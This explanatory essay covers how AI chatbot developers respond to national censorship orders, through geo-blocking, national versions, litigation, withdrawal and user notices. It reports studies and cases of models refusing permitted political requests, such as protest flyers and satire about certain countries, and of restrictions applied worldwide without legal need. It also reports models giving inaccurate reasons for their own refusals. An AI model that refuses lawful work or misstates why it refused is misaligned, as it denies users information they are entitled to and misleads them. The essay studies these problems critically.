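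Applying each country's restrictions everywhere limits what users in other countries can get from a model, and the restrictions add up. A chatbot that followed Thailand's ban on insulting the king, Turkey's orders about officials' relatives and Brazil's election rule worldwide would be of little use for discussing politics. Refusing more requests does not always satisfy the strictest regulator either, because China's national standard also limits how often a model may refuse.

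In March 2024, weeks after the row in India over Gemini's answer about Modi, Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers about elections there. It extended the restriction worldwide in a year when many countries voted. Google described this as caution, and no law required it. ChatGPT's filter on certain names also affected users in more than one country. Brian Hood had complained in Australia, but users elsewhere found that the chatbot broke off at his name.

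A model can also refuse requests worldwide without anyone having decided that it should. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from six companies, including one from Meta, which created and funded the board to review its moderation decisions. In March 2026 the researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others.

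The researchers sent every request from an Australian internet address and turned off the cloud providers' extra filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the Thai king and cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to royalty.

The board does not claim to know the cause. Concern for the user's safety may explain part of the gap, since carrying a protest flyer is more dangerous in Bangkok than in London, and Claude Opus 4's responses included the risk to individuals as one reason. The sample of ten places is also small. But a person in Sydney still faces a restriction that is not in Australian law.

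The Federal Trade Commission may take an interest in such cases. According to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), the commission asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to slant their answers to factual questions. Calvert considers the commission's premise speculative but thinks the problem the board found is real. The policy might cover a foreign restriction that a developer hid from Americans, although a refusal is not obviously a slanted answer.

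### What courts have decided about worldwide removal

Courts have disagreed for years about how far a national order can reach, mostly in cases about search engines and social networks. The Canadian order in *Google v. Equustek* (2017) arose after Equustek, a small maker of network equipment, accused its former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets. Datalink ignored several court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling through its websites. Google removed 345 pages from its Canadian search site, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and buyers could still find the old pages on Google's other sites.

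A judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so removing the sites only from Canadian results would have left most of the harm in place. "The Internet has no borders," Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority. She added that Google could ask for a change if it could show that the order made it break another country's law. Google later asked for a change but did not get one.

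The EU's Court of Justice took a different starting point in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). Europeans can ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages when someone searches for their name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted Google to remove such results from every version of its search engine. Google instead hid them from users who appeared to be in the complainant's country, and the CNIL fined it €100,000.

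The court sided mainly with Google. It noted that many countries outside the EU either do not recognise this right or balance privacy against the public's access to information differently, and held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. A search engine must remove the results for users across the EU and take steps that prevent, or at least seriously discourage, those users from finding them another way. However, the court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

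Nine days after its ruling in Google v CNIL, which left national authorities free to order search results delisted worldwide, the Court of Justice of the European Union left national courts free to order the worldwide removal of an insulting post about the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. Facebook had at first disabled the post only in Austria.

The CNIL reasoning applies well to chatbots. A claim about a mayor may be defamatory in one country and protected in another, and differences like this led the court to limit the duty to the EU. The standard of serious discouragement is also realistic for a model, because no filter stops every phrasing. A developer could use this standard to argue that a court should accept a small failure rate.

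The Canadian reasoning fits cases where the harm does not depend on where the user is, such as using AI to undress real people in photographs. A worldwide restriction on that function is easier to justify than one on a political claim, and xAI accepted a worldwide restriction on undressing for the Grok account. The order in Equustek was also easy to obey and to reverse, since Google only had to drop some websites from an index. A court-ordered restriction in a model's weights would be much harder to undo.

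The *Equustek* decision also puts the burden on the company to prove a conflict of laws. A developer that expects a worldwide order should therefore identify the specific foreign rule that complying would break, because a general complaint that other countries value free speech more will probably not be enough.

### Geo-blocking and its errors

Geo-blocking limits a restriction to the country that ordered it. xAI chose this method for images of real people in revealing clothing, and Google has used it for search results since 2016.

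This example uses invented numbers to compare blocking by location with refusing worldwide. A chatbot has 100 million users, 8 million of them in the country whose court made the order. In a given month, one user in 1,000 asks a question that the order covers, which makes 100,000 questions, 8,000 from inside the country and 92,000 from outside. The developer's location system wrongly places 2% of domestic users abroad and 2% of foreign users in the country. The table also includes a developer that blocks by language instead, assuming that 20 million users write in the country's main language and 6 million of them live there.

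| | Refuse worldwide | Geo-block | Go by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions stopped inside the country | 8,000 | 7,840 | 6,000 |
| Questions missed inside the country | 0 | 160 | 2,000 |
| Questions stopped outside the country | 92,000 | 1,840 | 14,000 |

The worldwide refusal blocks 160 more questions inside the country than the geo-block does, and about 90,000 more outside it. The estimate that the geo-block wrongly blocks 1,840 questions abroad is probably too high, because the system could place a mislocated user in any of about 200 countries. Few would be placed in this one, except those near its borders.

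The figure of 160 is probably too low, because people who want a banned answer are more likely than others to use a virtual private network. If a tenth of them did, about 800 questions would get through. Nine in ten would still be blocked, and a court applying the CNIL standard might well accept that.

Filters also stop lawful questions. Suppose that users ask ten related lawful questions, such as when the mayor's trial begins, for each covered one, and that the filter wrongly stops 5% of them. A worldwide filter would stop 50,000 lawful questions a month. Geo-blocking would stop 4,840, of which 3,920 would come from inside the country, and it would not help those users get lawful answers.

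#### Why language is a poor guide to location

Developers may be tempted to use a user's language as a substitute for location because the language is always available to the model. The user's internet address is not, so the provider would have to pass on the location. A model trained to follow the law of the user's country without being told the country would have to guess it from the conversation.

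Wang and Suresh (2026) found in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that models already guess which country's institutions a prompt refers to. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They asked in English and Chinese, under three system instructions, and coded by hand which country's institutions each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

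When instructed to give a single answer, the models relied on American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and on mainland China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. With no added instruction, the American-made models used Chinese rules for 42.9% of the Chinese prompts and almost none of the English ones. All seven models showed the same tendency.

Wang and Suresh did not study refusals, and their prompts had much less detail than real questions. They also tested only two languages and cannot tell whether the cause is training data, translation or hidden settings in the service. But their result suggests that a restriction relying on the model to infer a user's location could apply Chinese limits to a student in Toronto who writes in Chinese, and miss a user in Shanghai who writes in English. In the invented example, a developer that applies the restriction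 by language blocks 14,000 questions asked abroad and misses a quarter of those the court was concerned about.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers. That works for tax advice, where the user wants an answer for the right country, but it would not work for a banned claim, because a user who knew why the chatbot was asking could name another country.

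### Running a separate national version

A developer can build a separate version of its product for one country, with its own instructions, its own training or a local partner's model. This makes sense when a country's demands are too broad for filters, as in China, where the national standard includes tests of the model's unfiltered output.

In 2006 Google launched google.cn, a search engine that left out results the Chinese government banned and told users at the bottom of the page that local law was the reason. Google argued that a censored search engine that disclosed the omissions was better for Chinese users than an uncensored one that was slow and often unreachable. Critics replied that Google had become part of the censorship system.

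Maintaining a separate national version takes more work for a model than for a search index, because the developer has to test both models for safety after every update and decide which improvements to copy across. The national version also usually needs local staff, servers or partners, and the government can put pressure on all of them. However, its restrictions don't affect the versions used elsewhere, provided that the developer never trains the main model on the national version's output.

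OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a milder kind of national version. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, and is exploring pilots with other countries. According to OpenAI, governments consistently ask to build systems with the company that are more than translations. Adding a curriculum is not censorship, but a government that helps design a national version may also want a say in what content it excludes.

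### Contesting the order

A developer can challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it. If the developer wins, users there get the answer back and other companies gain a precedent. Google's dispute with the CNIL, for example, lasted from 2015 until March 2020, when France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's fine.

A company that challenges a blocking order in court usually has to comply in the meantime or risk penalties, and losing can leave the law worse for companies than before. X's petition in Karnataka ended in a 351-page judgment upholding the Indian government's notices, and the appeal has stalled. X had thousands of orders to show the court, but a developer that receives only an informal call from a ministry may have nothing to challenge.

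AI companies have an extra problem because an argument that defeats a blocking order may hurt them in later cases. A developer could argue that a law on intermediaries does not apply to it because its model writes its own answers. If the court agrees, the developer avoids the order but may have admitted that it is the author of those answers, which could leave it without safe harbour in a later defamation suit.

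Contesting an order works best where courts are independent and the order is in writing. Turkey's Constitutional Court, for example, has ruled against the government's use of Article 8/A more than once, but lower-court judges have continued to approve orders.

### Ignoring the order and accepting a block

A company without staff or assets in a country can refuse to comply. The state can then only block the service, which harms local users at least as much as the company.

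The outcome depends on how much each side wants the service to stay. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, refused to remove passages about the Turkish state's alleged links to militant groups in Syria. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in every language for almost three years, until the Constitutional Court ruled in December 2019 that the block violated freedom of expression. The foundation could wait for the block to end because it sells no advertising.

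X could not wait as long in Brazil. In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered it to block accounts he was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, which left it without the legal representative that Brazilian law requires. On 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil, where it had more than 20 million users. He threatened anyone who reached it through a virtual private network with a fine of 50,000 reais a day. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company Musk also controls, to cover X's fines.

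Within a week the rival network Bluesky had gained more than two million users, most of them Brazilian. X gave in, blocking the accounts, naming a representative and paying 28.6 million reais, and Moraes let it return on 8 October.

The case did not settle whether a court can order removals abroad, since the suspension applied only in Brazil. It did show that a court can get its way without that power, because losing a large market was enough to make X comply. The same pressure applies to chatbot developers, perhaps more strongly, because users can switch to a rival chatbot without losing followers. As the Starlink order showed, a judge may also go after a developer's sister company if it has money in the country.

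Developers can sometimes ignore an order without consequences, as with the Turkish order against Grok's account. Ignoring an order is riskier for the developer of a standalone chatbot, because a state can block the chatbot without also blocking a social network that millions of people use.

### Leaving the market

A developer can also withdraw its service from a country instead of waiting for the government to block it. Google did this in China in March 2010, after hackers attacked its systems and the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. It stopped censoring google.cn and redirected users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which the authorities then filtered. Google gave up about a third of the Chinese search market, and most of that share went to Baidu, a domestic rival that censored its results.

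Leaving a country is the most drastic response for users, because they lose every lawful answer along with the forbidden ones. It may still be right when the alternative is to hand over users' conversations or to lie to them. A credible threat to leave can also win better terms, but only if the government wants the service to stay. A state that already has a local chatbot industry may be glad to see a foreign competitor go.

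A developer can withdraw one function from a country and keep the rest available. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014 over a law that made it pay publishers for excerpts, and reopened it in 2022 after the law changed. Search and Gmail stayed available throughout. A chatbot company could similarly switch off only image editing in a country, which would be a narrower restriction than the blocks that Indonesia and Malaysia imposed on Grok.

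A withdrawal has no effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### What developers promise to tell users

A user who knows that a law has blocked an answer can look for it elsewhere or complain to a politician, so it matters whether developers disclose the reason.

OpenAI has made the most specific promises. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, commits the company to being transparent when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for instance because of local laws, and especially when the change could affect fundamental human rights. The document also bars localisation from overriding its stronger rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A law can therefore change what ChatGPT says, but OpenAI is supposed to disclose significant changes.

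OpenAI went further in its February 2026 statement on localisation. It promised that ChatGPT will mark in each response any content it leaves out for legal reasons, and will give the type of information and the reason without revealing the content. ChatGPT will also mark anything it adds. OpenAI said that localisation may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. This last promise is difficult to keep if a law bans a true statement, because leaving out a fact changes the balance, and the notice is then the user's only remaining protection.

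OpenAI's other documents leave some doubt about how this will work. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said that OpenAI would never use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. A system message is the easiest way to apply a national restriction, and the company has not explained whether a court-ordered omission would count. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

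These promises cover the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models to follow the same principles, so a news app that runs on an OpenAI model could hide a restriction that ChatGPT would have to disclose.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, describing the character and judgement it wants the model to have. Under the constitution, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Claude should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Following these rules would rule out deflection, but users might still not learn that a law was the reason for a refusal.

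When Google removes Search results after a legal request, it usually adds a note to the results page and links to the archive Lumen. It does not appear to have committed to similar disclosure for Gemini. While Gemini's election restrictions applied, users saw only a message that it couldn't help with elections and political figures.

X labels posts that it withholds in a country because of a legal demand, so a Turkish user may be able to see that Grok's reply is missing. xAI has also published some of Grok's standing instructions, but it does not appear to have promised any such notice in private conversations.

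| Developer | What it has promised or does | Does the user learn that a law was the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A notice in each ChatGPT response from which it omits content for legal reasons | Yes, if it keeps the promise |
| Anthropic | Claude tells users what it can't help with | Not necessarily |
| Google | Notes about legal removals in Search | In Search, usually; no known promise for Gemini |
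| xAI | Labels on posts that X withholds | For posts on X; no known promise for private answers |

The notice has to come from the company, because a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. In the Oversight Board's tests, refusals sometimes cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but the same models then wrote the requested flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini's reference to Thai law may likewise come from its training data and not from a decision by Google. If a filter blocks an answer because of a court order, the filtering software can add an accurate message.

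The Oversight Board wants each notice to identify the country and the restriction, and to cover informal government pressure as well as formal requests. OpenAI's February promise covers only legal requirements and does not commit the company to naming the country. A request from a minister's office that is not legally binding could therefore change ChatGPT's answers without being covered by that promise, although the broader commitment in the Model Spec might still apply.

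### The Global Network Initiative's advice

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, researchers and human rights groups, began in 2008 after American companies drew heavy criticism for their conduct in China. Yahoo, for example, had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them sentence the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison. The initiative wrote its guidelines for cases like these, and its 2025 policy brief adapts them to AI.

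The Global Network Initiative advises companies to test each demand against international human rights law's standards of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, and to push back or limit their compliance if it fails. In an annex, it recommends that companies interpret each demand narrowly, challenge it if it is disproportionate, and make sure that both they and the government document it. It also advises them to decide in advance what to do when officials give no written order or skip their own country's procedure. Its other recommendations are to keep records, report to the board, and notify users of restrictions where the law allows.

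Following these steps, a developer that received the order about the mayor would first ask for a written version stating the forbidden claim, the legal basis, the territory and an end date. It would read the order narrowly, as covering the claim that the mayor took bribes but not the mayor's trial, voting record or other scandals. It would then geo-block the claim rather than change the model's weights, tell users in that country why the answer is missing, and publish what it can about the order.

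A developer that reads the order narrowly also needs to test its filter, because a filter that blocks a tenth of lawful questions about the mayor has the same effect as a broad reading.

In a short version of its guidance for safety staff, the Global Network Initiative recommends that companies involve them when assessing a government demand, since such demands can affect their work. This is sensible because the people who train refusals about weapons or suicide are often the ones who would have to build in a political refusal, and they know best what else it might suppress.

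The initiative returned to the subject in November 2026, when its members and outside experts discussed demands on AI services. Abdalla (2026) reports in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that they covered both restrictions on what models write and requests for users' data. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, pointed out that AI companies may hold prompts, whole conversations and information inferred from them. What a government can obtain depends on what a company keeps and whether it can link the data to a person.

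Shreya Tewari, the initiative's policy lead, described requests for the identity of whoever typed a given prompt. In one American case, child abuse investigators used such a request to identify a ChatGPT user. Abdalla considers that request properly limited but warns that others could misuse the technique.

A geo-block that filters out banned questions in one country can also record who asked them, and the government that banned the questions may want those records. A developer can reduce this risk by counting blocked questions without storing which accounts asked them. The totals are enough to report failure rates to a court.

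An obvious weakness of the guidelines is that much of their advice depends on what the law permits. A state that issues secret orders can forbid both the notice to users and the publication. Governments are no more open themselves. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Oversight Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the board sent freedom of information requests in five countries in the summer of 2026 about official pressure on AI companies, and the authorities declined all of them.

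### Whether companies should judge a country's laws

Many people object to companies deciding which national laws to obey. Brazil's judges and legislators answer to Brazilians in ways that a board in California does not. When Moraes suspended X, his supporters saw a foreign billionaire refusing to obey the law that every Brazilian company follows.

X's record strengthens the objection. In May 2023, the day before Turkey's elections, it restricted some posts in Turkey at the government's demand. Musk defended this by saying the alternative was a slowdown of the whole service. A year later he refused to obey Brazil's Supreme Court. A company that applies a principle in one country but not another may be following its owner's politics or its commercial interests.

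Human rights standards partly answer the objection that developers who resist national laws impose foreign values, because a developer can apply them without judging whether a law is good policy. Sometimes the country's own courts have also set limits. For example, a developer that resists an Article 8/A order against ordinary criticism can cite the Turkish Constitutional Court's 2019 judgment.

The standards leave plenty of room for judgement, though, and a company will be tempted to resolve doubts in its own favour. If a developer published its reasons for obeying one order and contesting another, outsiders could check whether it treated similar cases alike.

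The opposite objection is that a developer becomes complicit by obeying an unjust law, even if it does so only in the country that made the law. Geo-blocking keeps content available abroad but still withholds it from that country's own citizens. A Turkish voter has more use for an allegation about a Turkish deputy minister than a Canadian reader does. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* focuses on restrictions that spread to countries with free speech. That is a real problem, but stopping the spread does not help people in the country where the restriction began.

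Whether a developer should stay in a country depends on what the government requires of it. A chatbot that withholds one claim, says so, and answers everything else probably leaves people better informed than a block would, especially if the local alternative refuses more and explains less. The case for staying is much weaker if the government also forbids the notice, because users may then mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. If the government demands the names of users who asked about the claim, complying would help punish them, and refusing is the only defensible response, even if it leads to a block.
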